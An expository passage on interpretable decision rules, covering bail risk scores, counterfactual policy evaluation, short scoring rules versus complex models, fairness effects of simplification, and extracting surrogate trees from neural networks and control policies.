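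Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this assumption by comparing judges. Cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants each, lenient judges release 90 and strict judges release 70. The researchers know the outcomes of the lenient judges' 90, so they can remove the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest and count how many of the remaining 70 missed their trial. If 7 did, compared with 10 of the 70 whom the strict judges released, then using the model leads to fewer missed trials at the same release rate. This method can test only policies stricter than those of the lenient judges, because nobody knows what the defendants whom those judges jailed would have done if released.

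The comparison also counts only missed court dates. Judges may care more about violent crime, or about treating racial groups equally, and a policy that does better on one measure could do worse on another. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such measures and still found gains, but only in simulations. In practice, a judge may overrule the model in just those cases where it would have helped.

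*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates who decide on bail in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. This disagreement is bad for defendants, but it lets researchers compare similar people who received different decisions. Once the researchers had set aside cases that no good tree could explain, a small decision tree could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of most of the magistrates. Such a tree is short enough for a person to learn and apply. But it predicts what a magistrate will do, so a newcomer who followed it would also copy the magistrate's mistakes.

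If past decisions were partly random, researchers can reweight the records to estimate the results of a different policy. Suppose a court randomly released 100 of 400 defendants of a certain type, and 10 of them missed their trial. Counting each released defendant four times gives an estimate of 40 missed trials if the court had released all 400. A randomised trial introduces this chance on purpose, but Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding medical care at random is often unethical. Reweighting fails completely if people of some type never received the action, because there is nobody to count.

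### Changing a policy only where the data allow

When a policy follows a fixed rule, its data never show what would have happened if the rule had given the same person a different result. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges receive a risk score that includes a warning flag for violent crime. A defendant gets two points for a current violent charge, or three if he is 20 or younger, and further points for a pending charge and for earlier convictions. The flag appears at four points or more. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a different cut-off would be better, using data from an experiment that randomized whether the judge saw the score in each of 1,891 cases. But no judge saw a flag for a defendant with three points, or a score without a flag for a defendant with five.

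The researchers assumed a limit on how much the effect of showing a flag, or of showing a score without one, could change with each extra point. They based the limit on how much the measured effects varied. Below four points, showing a score without a flag had much the same effect on violent crime at every total, so they allowed this effect to change by at most 4.7 percentage points for each extra point. The effect at five points could then differ from the effect at three by at most 9.4 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error. The effect of showing a flag jumped between totals of five and six, so the limit for flags was so loose that the researchers could learn almost nothing from the data about flagging people with fewer than four points.

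For each possible cut-off, the researchers calculated the worst result compatible with these limits, then chose the cut-off whose worst result was best. They could estimate the current cut-off's result directly from the experiment, so they would change it only if an alternative did better even in its worst case. If a new violent crime is judged less than 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the cut-off to six points, which would remove 95% of the flags. Otherwise, it keeps the old cut-off. Many people would consider a violent crime much more than 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them this experiment gives no reason to change the rule.

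The safety of this method depends on the assumption of gradual change, which cannot be confirmed from the data, and the researchers accepted a confidence level of only 80%. Caution can also mean smaller gains. In one of their numerical examples, the cautious policy improved the average outcome by 2.5%, while the best possible policy would have improved it by 4.2%. When they applied the method to the score's recommendation on cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

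### When people know the rule

The estimates so far assume that people behave as they did before the rule changed, but some people will change what they do once they know the rule that affects them. Dane County's score has public weights and cut-offs, and even an unpublished policy is hard to keep secret if many people have to learn it.

Suppose the bank that deducts points from applicants who type their names without capital letters has 1,000 applicants. In this invented example, 200 of them omit the capitals, and 40 of those would default, as would 40 of the other 800. If the bank lends only to those who use capitals, 5% of its loans go bad. If a newspaper then prints the rule and everyone starts using capitals, the bank lends to all 1,000 applicants and 8% of its loans go bad, because capitals no longer help it identify likely defaulters. A held-out test on old applications would not have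 revealed the problem, since those applicants did not know the rule.

The result is different if the rule rewards low debts. An applicant who pays off a credit card to improve her score may actually become more likely to repay the loan. She has merely gamed the rule if the change she made has no effect on repayment, and the bank cannot determine that from a correlation in its old records. Here too, the bank needs to know the effect of an action, this time the applicant's.

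If anyone can gain five points with a trick, the bank could cancel the advantage by raising the cut-off from 50 to 55. But it would then refuse an applicant with 52 points who has never heard of the trick. The bank could also retrain its model on recent applicants, though later applicants may adapt to the new version.

Some features are harder to manipulate than others. A defendant in Dane County cannot change his age or his past convictions. The score adds four points for missing two or more court dates in the past two years, but he can avoid them only by appearing in court, as the court wants. The current charge is easier to manipulate because other people choose it. A police officer who knows that a violent charge adds at least two points could choose the charge to trigger or avoid the flag, and the same number of points would then no longer indicate the same risk.

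## When does a short rule perform as well as a complex model?

A judge who wants a bail rule she can apply from memory has to know how her decisions affect defendants. There also has to be a short rule that predicts about as well as the best model. Researchers have found such rules for several kinds of decisions about people, and have a theory of why they should be common where outcomes are hard to predict. For other tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, no known short rule predicts nearly as well as a neural network.

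### What counts as short

Suppose a clinic refers a patient to a specialist if she has at least five of nine signs. A nurse can learn this rule in seconds, but a decision tree that asks about one sign at a time needs 252 end points to express it. The nurse can stop as soon as she has found five signs present or five absent. If she stops at "refer", her last answer was the fifth yes, and the other four can be anywhere among the earlier questions. She may stop after five, six, seven, eight or nine questions, which gives

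1 + 5 + 15 + 35 + 70 = 126

ways to reach "refer". This equals C(9,4), the number of ways to choose four things out of nine. There are just as many ways to reach "do not refer", so the tree has 2·C(9,4) = 252 end points. Asking the questions in a different order doesn't help, because all the signs count equally. A rule to refer patients with an odd number of the nine signs needs even more end points, 2⁹ = 512, because the last sign can always change the answer.

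A scoring rule can express "at least five" in one line, with one point per sign and a threshold of five. But no scoring rule for the nine signs can express "an odd number", just as a single unit cannot compute "exactly one of the two". The nurse could still apply the odd-number rule easily by turning a card over each time she finds a sign.

A rule can also become shorter when someone defines the right feature. Doctors can ask a single question, whether a patient's body mass index is at least 30. A decision tree that asks about height and weight separately needs many questions to approximate the same boundary.

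*Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, reports a similar distinction by the philosopher Räz. People can read a linear model because its formula is simple, and a tree because it divides up the cases simply. Someone who searches only among trees may therefore miss a rule that could be written in one line as a points score.

### A bail rule with two facts

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on his promise to return or set bail, which many defendants cannot afford. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 such decisions about people charged with non-violent offences in a large city. The judges released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date.

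The researchers first trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. It used 64 facts about the charges and the defendant. They then looked for a rule that a judge could apply in her head. Their general method, select-regress-and-round, has three steps:

1. Select a few features, adding one at a time.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those features alone, using a version that shrinks weak weights to zero.
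3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is M, and round each to the nearest whole number.

The third step amounts to

points = round(M × weight / size of the largest weight)

For example, if M is 3 and the weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the points are 3, −2, 1 and 0, so the last feature drops out of the rule.

For the bail rule, the researchers chose the two features themselves, because experts already knew that age and missed court dates predict whether someone will appear. They set M to 10 and got this table.

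| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Suppose the judge releases everyone who scores below 10.5. A 23-year-old who has missed one court date gets 6 + 6 = 12 points, so the judge sets bail. A 45-year-old who has missed two gets 2 + 8 = 10, so she releases him. She would also release everyone over 50, however many court dates they had missed, because their total can't exceed 10. She can see this in the table, and change the table if she finds it unacceptable.

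Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants and that 13.6% would miss a court date. It would require bail from about half as many people as the judges did, with almost no increase in missed court dates. At the same release rate, the random forest did almost as well, so using the other 62 facts made almost no difference.

These figures include estimates for defendants who had to post bail, so they again depend on the assumption that the judges had no relevant information beyond the records. The researchers tested how much this assumption matters in two ways, first by repeating the estimate separately for each judge. The result was always about 12–14%, even for judges whose decisions matched the rule's in nearly 80% of their cases, so most of the outcomes were already known.

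They then imagined a hidden trait, such as seeming sympathetic in court, that doubles a defendant's odds of release and doubles or halves his odds of missing a court date. Such a trait typically changed the estimate by about half a percentage point, and one that tripled the odds changed it by about one point. Both shifts are larger than the 0.3-point difference between the rule and the judges. The study therefore does not show whether the rule would slightly raise or lower the number of missed court dates, but it gives good reason to think the change would be small.

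### Do judges already follow short rules?

The rule did better than the judges partly because it treats similar defendants alike. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. As a group, the judges released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

Each judge might still be following her own short rule. The small decision trees that reproduced most of the Harris County magistrates' decisions involve at most five questions in a row. Manchanda and colleagues note that this fits Dhami and Ayton's earlier finding that British courts decided bail by checking a few facts in a fixed order.

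But the researchers had first removed the cases that no good tree could explain. These made up about 18% of the total, and up to a third for some magistrates. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining cases and gets the removed ones wrong, it matches only about 70% of the total. The magistrates also refused release without payment in 82.5% of cases, so someone who always guessed "refuse" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore averaged each tree's success rate on refusals with its success rate on releases. This average was 93% for one magistrate but only 75% for another.

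Of 100 removed cases whose files were reviewed, some had mistakes on the form and others involved charges in another county. In the rest, the magistrate had responded to something said at the hearing that the court's database does not record, such as how violent an assault had been. The magistrates seem to follow short rules in many cases, but they had good reasons for some of their departures from those rules.

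The magistrates also follow different rules. Age mattered for all 21, but they used it differently. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time.

### Twenty-two other problems

Bail might be an unusually easy case for a short rule, so Jung and colleagues tried their method on 22 public datasets with 11 to 93 features each, including ones on credit approval, heart disease and poisonous mushrooms. With at most five features and points between −3 and 3, the rules had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression with all the features. Rounding the weights lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point.

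The random forest averaged 0.92, which means it ranked a random pair of cases wrongly 8% of the time, compared with 13% for the short rules. The bail result, where a short rule matched the forest, was therefore better than average for a short rule. The choice of datasets also favoured short rules, because the researchers included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given features, which ruled out images, for example.

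Why does so little information go such a long way? When someone has to choose between two actions, an error in the score matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. Jung and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Suppose a short rule's scores equal a full model's scores plus random errors, and that all of these follow bell curves. Let γ be the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the full model's scores among cases with the same outcome. Then

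AUC of the short rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the full model's AUC is 0.90 and γ is 0.5, the short rule's AUC is Φ(1.28/1.22), or about 0.85. In the 22 datasets γ averaged only 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88.

The formula explains only part of the result, because the full model in these calculations was a logistic regression, which also adds up a separate contribution from each feature. It shows why a short rule can match logistic regression, but not when one can match a random forest. A forest can also learn combinations such as "exactly one of these two features is present", which a table of points for separate features cannot express.

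In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes that rounding the weights of a regression does not tend to give accurate scoring rules, and recommends having a computer search directly for the best whole-number points. Jung and colleagues compared their rounding method with one such search, which could run for up to six hours per model. Both methods averaged 86% accuracy. The search found the best possible points for only 7 of the 22 datasets in the time allowed, but even on those 7 it did almost no better than rounding. Rounding therefore seems good enough, at least for very short rules.

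### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin argues that people should not assume they have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. One of her examples is a rule that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if he or she is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

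Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. The program, CORELS, looked for the list of rules that minimised

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, for instance, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The program took less than a minute to prove that no other list did better by this measure.

The three rules made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. Entering that many facts gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

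Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, however, because experts designed it by hand, and other complex models may do better. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO was a better test. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model that predicts who will default on a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead, and she reports that the opaque models were no more accurate.

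She explains this with the Rashomon set, the set of near-best models. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) make this argument more precise in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They measure the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given type that are nearly as good as the best. They prove that the set contains a simple model if, among other conditions, the simple models can closely approximate the complex ones.

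The approximation condition is essential, since a large set may contain no simple model. Suppose patients have an illness exactly when they have an odd number of nine signs, and all combinations of signs are equally common. Thousands of models might fit this pattern and differ only on a few patients with a rare tenth sign. All would be almost perfectly accurate, but a small tree would do no better than guessing, because any path that leaves out one of the nine signs ends with as many sick patients as healthy ones.

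The 2019 paper also suggests a quick first check, which is to run several standard methods on the same data before starting a long search for a simple model. If very different methods reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. Similar accuracy is only a hint, because the methods could all have found the same complicated pattern, as they might with the nine signs.

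### Why unpredictable outcomes favour simple models

Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on events no database contains, such as whether he finds a job. Statisticians call this unpredictable part of an outcome noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise tends to lead analysts to simpler models.

An example shows how noise affects a comparison between models. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of cases and another about 15%, and chance events then reverse a fifth of the outcomes. The first model's new error rate is

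0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

and the second's is 0.29. The gap between them has shrunk from five percentage points to three, so more models now count as nearly the best. Results also become more erratic. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, and for the first model it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Semenova and colleagues prove that noise increases this variance and show that higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. Flexible models are affected most because they can fit chance events in the training data. An analyst who checks her models on separate cases will notice this and switch to something simpler, such as a shallower tree. A larger share of shallow trees than of deep ones perform nearly as well as the best tree of their depth, so she may find one that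 is simpler still.

The researchers tested parts of this argument. When they added noise to four real datasets and used standard validation on held-out data, they selected shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, simpler families of models had larger Rashomon ratios. The researchers also proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions.

More data can offset the noise. In their mathematical bound, the main term grows with

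√(variance / number of training cases)

so if the variance doubles, doubling the number of cases cancels the effect. The argument is therefore strongest when data are scarce. A bank with 100 million loans may be able to use a complicated pattern that would mislead a bank with a thousand.

Noise also depends on what people record. If the clerks in Harris County recorded how violent each assault was, some decisions that now look random would become predictable. A simple model may match a complex one only because both lack the same important fact. In that case, collecting that fact would help more than changing the model.

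Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the noise argument against Breiman, who claimed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for readability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that the B applies to CART, the program Breiman helped develop in 1984, and not to trees in general. CART chooses one question at a time without searching for the best whole tree.

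For example, suppose the outcome follows the "exactly one of the two" pattern and all four combinations of a and b are equally common. Asking about only a or only b doesn't improve the prediction, so a program that adds a question only when it helps immediately would add none. A program that compares whole trees would find one with four end points that is always right. Modern programs can often do this kind of search in seconds or minutes.

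Breiman had already heard a similar objection from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company now called FICO. Hoadley found that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

But nobody could apply a scorecard with 27 features from memory. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she includes additive models with a separate curve for each feature. Much of her evidence therefore shows that a readable model can match an opaque one, but not that a policy simple enough to use from memory can. The bail table is closer to such a policy, since a judge could memorise its ten entries.

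### Tasks with no known short rule

Rudin accepts that neural networks are far better than simple models at recognising images and processing language. She calls these problems non-noisy, because a photograph that shows a chair always shows a chair. The noise argument therefore gives no reason to expect a simple model to do as well on them. A rule about individual pixels would fail, since the same pixel can be dark in one photograph of a chair and bright in another.

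A problem without noise can still have a short rule, such as "exactly one of the two". Chess also has no noise, since the position determines which moves win, but nobody has found a short rule that replaces the long tables of best moves for positions with only a few pieces.

Researchers can make an image classifier partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. She reports that it is about as accurate as an ordinary network. A birdwatcher can see which comparisons led to an answer, but she can't apply the rule on her own because she needs the network to calculate the similarities.

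People can sometimes supply the missing features. A radiologist can answer the short question "Does the X-ray show a shadow on the lung?", but no one could write it as a short rule about pixels. A policy for people may therefore be much shorter than the same policy for a computer, as long as different people answer its questions the same way.

Rudin writes that complex neural networks have made no impression on many noisy problems "because they can't". Her team's experience predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes supports this, since complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could understand the regression model, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than a better algorithm could have.

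The general claim is harder to establish. Across the 22 datasets of Jung and colleagues, the random forest was clearly better than the short rules on average. But two of the datasets came from chess endings, which have no noise, so that average doesn't settle the question either. The failure of earlier complex models also doesn't prove that later ones will fail.

An organisation can find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a short rule. Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model for important decisions should have to report how well readable models do on the same task. According to Grote and Buchholz, there is a real trade-off between accuracy and readability only if no model offers both and each option is better in some way that matters. They argue that people can often resolve it without a moral judgment once they specify what the model is for. The bail study involved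 no such trade-off, because the short rule was as accurate as the forest. If the forest is five points better on some other problem, someone who needs only the predictions can choose it, but a medic without a computer can't use it.

### How simplifying can harm fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simple rules can make decisions less fair, although people often hope for the opposite because anyone can check a simple rule. They consider an institution that ranks applicants by true merit, which depends on applicants' features but not on their social group. One group is disadvantaged, so fewer of its members have features that indicate high merit. A simple rule, as they define it, uses only some of the features and gives all applicants who match on those features their average score.

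They use the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 applicants with equal grades compete for 50 places, and half the applicants come from a disadvantaged group. Students with strong essays will later score 80 on average, and those with weak essays 40. Sixty advantaged applicants and thirty disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays.

| How the college fills its 50 places | Average later score | Places for the disadvantaged group |
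|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 58 | 25 |
| Ignores essays but prefers the advantaged group | 64 | 0 |
| First admits disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then draws lots | 70 | 38 |
| Reads every essay and draws lots among the strong ones | 80 | 17 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule of this kind, some more complex rule is at least as good on both measures and sometimes better on both. In the example, the third policy beats the first. They also prove that simplifying creates a reason to discriminate. A college that reads every essay learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it ignores the essays, an applicant's group becomes a clue to how good their essay is, and the college can raise its average score by rejecting disadvantaged applicants.

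Something similar may have happened when some American cities and states stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial differences in callbacks then increased. One interpretation is that employers began to use race as a substitute for the missing information.

The theorem does not mean that the most accurate model is the fairest. In the table, reading every essay gives the disadvantaged group fewer places than drawing lots does. The policy that does better on both measures also treats equally good essays differently depending on who wrote them, which the law may not allow. The theorem also does not determine how large the improvement will be. In the bail study, 62 extra facts barely improved the predictions, so a more complex rule would have added little accuracy, though it might still have changed which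 groups went free.

### Rules that are easy to read and hard to explain

A model made up entirely of short rules can also be difficult to explain. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) strictly defines an explanation as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's output whatever the other facts are. Every fact in the set must be necessary for that guarantee.

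The three rules from Broward County predict that a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence will not be arrested. Her age and single offence guarantee this prediction, because none of the rules applies to a 30-year-old with one offence. Her sex and single offence also guarantee it, whatever her age. Even in this tiny model, the same prediction has two correct explanations, and a person has to check all three rules to find either one.

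Checking becomes much harder when there are many rules and they can contradict each other. Suppose a bank has one rule that accepts applicants with high incomes and another that refuses those who have missed two payments. If an applicant fits both, the bank needs a way to choose between them, and a high income no longer guarantees acceptance. Siala and colleagues show that a person can read an explanation directly from a rule if no rules conflict and none contains an unnecessary condition.

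In tests of popular programs, the rule sets from Orange had 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules with different outputs could apply to the same case. The figure for Boomer was 99%, partly because it deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. Decision trees avoid such conflicts because each case follows only one path, but many of the trees tested contained conditions that could be deleted without changing any prediction. Trees from a program that searches for the best whole tree had fewer of these unnecessary conditions.

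Marques-Silva and Ignatiev had already proved that finding such an explanation is NP-hard for decision lists, in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not. This means no known method is fast for every long list, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof is about the worst case as lists grow, so a list of three rules can still be explained by hand. Applying a list is also much easier than explaining its output, since a person only has to go down the list until a rule fits. A clerk could use a long list correctly every day and still be unable to tell an applicant which facts had decided her case.

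## How is a simple rule extracted from a complex model?

Suppose Ana's bank has a network that predicts defaults well, and its analysts want a rule that a clerk can apply. They could fit a short rule directly to past loans, or they could fit one to the network's outputs. A rule fitted to the outputs is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complex one. The analysts don't need to understand the network's weights to build it, because they can run the network, record its outputs, and fit the rule to those.

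### Copying a model's outputs

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect past applications, ignoring who repaid.
2. Run the network on each one and record its output, "accept" or "refuse", as the label.
3. Invent further applications and label them in the same way.
4. Fit a small decision tree or a short list of rules to these labels.
5. Run the network and the new rule on applications that played no part in steps 1 to 4, and count how often they match.

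The share of matches is called the surrogate's fidelity. The invented applications in step 3 make this method better than fitting a rule to real loans in two ways. A bank with 2,000 past loans can label a million invented applications by running the network, while getting more real outcomes would require lending more money and waiting. The labels also contain no noise, because the network gives the same output for two people with identical records, even though one may repay and the other default.

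Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe an early program of this kind, TREPAN, from the mid-1990s. It starts with a tree that gives everyone the same answer, then adds one question at a time where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. To find that place, it calculates for each end point of the tree

share of all cases that arrive there × share of those on which tree and network disagree

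An end point that receives 20% of cases and disagrees with the network on 30% of them scores 0.06. One that receives 5% of cases and disagrees on 50% of them scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits the first one.

Ordinary tree programs have less data for each new question as the tree grows. If four questions each divide 303 heart patients in half, only about 19 are left for choosing the fifth. TREPAN generates enough artificial patients to have at least 1,000 for choosing each question. Its questions can also test whether at least m of n conditions are true, so "at least five of these nine signs" takes only one question. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions per tree and compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data.

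| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene starting points in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copied trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the difference on gene starting points was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, and for protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. But C4.5 builds its trees one question at a time, and a program that searches for the best whole tree might have narrowed the gap.

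TREPAN can generate impossible cases because it draws each feature separately from the values in the training data. For example, it might generate an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of credit history. The tree may then use some of its few questions on applicants who could not exist.

### Inventing cases where the tree needs them

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, estimate which combinations of features occur together by describing the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They then draw new cases from this mixture, restricted to those that would reach the part of the decision tree they are working on. An older method drew cases without this restriction and threw away those that didn't reach that part. If reaching it takes five questions that each keep half the cases, the older method has to draw 32,000 cases to keep 1,000.

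The researchers proved that, with enough invented cases, their tree approaches the one the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. Even that tree may differ from the model it imitates, because a small tree can't reproduce every complicated function.

To test their method, Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, extracted a tree from a random forest that predicts type 2 diabetes from medical records. They report an AUC of 0.84 for the forest, compared with 0.80 for the best of three readable models fitted directly to the data. This advantage is uncertain, since the test set had only about 20 patients with diabetes. The extracted tree had a fidelity of 0.94, which is an AUC measured against the forest's outputs rather than the share of matching answers.

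Three physicians who read the tree noticed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classed those with an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection, as low-risk. The physicians suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who had probably also advised them on preventing diabetes. The researchers then checked the records of 9,370 patients of other healthcare providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, patients with no visit in the past year had diabetes more often than those with one visit.

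So the forest had learned a pattern much like the one about asthma and pneumonia. A clinic that used the forest to allocate preventive care might withdraw that care from the people whom the care had protected. The diagnoses involved mattered only within one group of patients, so none of them appeared in a list of the forest's 40 most influential features.

The second test was a standard control problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. A tree with 15 nodes, counting both questions and end points, showed that the controller's choice depended on the cart's position, although the physics depends only on the other three numbers. The controller also treated left and right differently. In the simulation, the cart always started in about the same place and the pole usually fell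 to the left first, so the controller might fail under different starting conditions.

These discoveries are useful even if nobody applies the trees by hand. However, repeating the extraction may produce a different tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest. With 2,000 invented patients per question, two trees had the same question in the same position only 52% of the time, and this rose to 67% with 20,000. For the older method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

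### Balancing fidelity against length

A longer rule can usually imitate a model more closely, so someone has to decide how much fidelity to give up for brevity. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, include this choice in their search for rules. An outer rule picks out a group, such as men under 50, and inner rules make predictions for that group. One inner rule, extracted from a network that diagnoses depression, predicts depression for a man under 50 who has been depressed before and now has insomnia, melancholy and tiredness.

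Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, describe a later version called MUSE. It gives each possible set of rules a score, which is a weighted sum of five parts. A set scores higher if

- its rules agree with the network,
- they cover many patients,
- few patients match two rules at once,
- the rules contain few conditions, and
- the outer and inner levels use different features.

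In the experiments, the researchers also allowed no more than 20 rules and 5 groups. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so MUSE uses an approximate search that is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the highest possible score. This guarantee is of little use because MUSE starts from a large fixed total and deducts points for each disagreement, overlap and extra condition. A set with no rules misses only the points for coverage, so with equal weights it would already score at least half of the maximum.

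In experiments, MUSE imitated a five-layer network on the records of about 33,000 people, some of them diagnosed with depression. With an average of 10 conditions per rule, its fidelity was about 80%, while competing methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Only 1–2% of cases matched more than one rule.

In a study with 33 participants, people who read MUSE's rules answered 94.5% of questions about them correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rule. But they took an average of 160 seconds per question, which is too slow for a doctor with a patient waiting. The questions tested only whether people understood the rules. If the rules match the network's output for 80% of patients, someone who understands them perfectly will still be wrong about that output for one patient in five.

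### What a fidelity score leaves open

Suppose a yes-or-no model is 90% accurate and its surrogate agrees with it on 92% of cases. The surrogate's accuracy depends on how often the model is right in the other 8%. If the model is right in all of those cases, the surrogate is wrong in all of them, and its accuracy is 90 − 8 = 82%. If the model is wrong in all of them, the surrogate is right, and its accuracy is 90 + 8 = 98%.

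When TREPAN extracted a decision tree from a neural network that predicted gene starting points, the tree disagreed with the network in 14.3% of cases. The tree's accuracy was only 3 points lower, so it must have been right where the network was wrong in about 5.7% of all cases. Such disagreements are useful when a surrogate will replace the model as a policy, because its own accuracy then matters more than its fidelity, but when the aim is to explain what the model does, every disagreement is an error.

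A high average fidelity can also hide a group for which the surrogate is useless. If 20 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have recently arrived from abroad, a surrogate could disagree with the network about every one of them and still have a fidelity of 98%. To detect this, the bank would have to measure fidelity separately for newcomers, and someone would first have to think of checking that group. Inventing more cases helps only if they include newcomers.

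A surrogate may also reach the same outputs from different features. Suppose the bank's network refuses people with high debts, and the surrogate refuses people who rent their homes. If nearly all applicants with high debts rent and few others do, the two will nearly always agree. The surrogate would then wrongly attribute Ana's refusal to the fact that she rents. If many people without high debts later start renting, the surrogate will refuse applicants whom the network accepts. *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a surrogate as an alternative way to reach the same or similar predictions.

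The analysts can test for this by running both models on made-up tenants who have no debts, much as researchers swapped the markers on X-rays. Even a perfect copy would have the same faults as the original model.

### Copying a sequence of actions

Imitation is harder when each action affects what happens next. If a surrogate for a driving program disagrees with it on 1% of steps, and the disagreements are independent, the chance that the two agree on 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One disagreement may then lead to more. A small steering error can take the car towards the edge of the road, where the original program never drove, so the surrogate has no examples of how to get back.

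In 2011 Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAGGER. The method lets the surrogate act, records the situations the surrogate reaches, and labels each with what the original model would have done there. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new surrogate, and repeats. The training data then include the surrogate's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adds a second correction in an algorithm called VIPER. DAGGER treats all disagreements with the original model as equally bad, although most may be harmless. For example, a corridor might have a prize of 30 points behind a door near its left end and a prize of 29.5 points at its right end. The original model walks left and goes through the door. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the model everywhere except at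 the door, which it walks past, so it gets nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but gets 29.5 points.

VIPER therefore gives each situation a weight:

weight = value of the original model's action − value of the worst action

The value of an action is the total reward expected after the original model takes it. In the video game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large just before it arrives. VIPER copies situations into the training data in proportion to their weights, so more of the tree's questions deal with the moments that decide the game.

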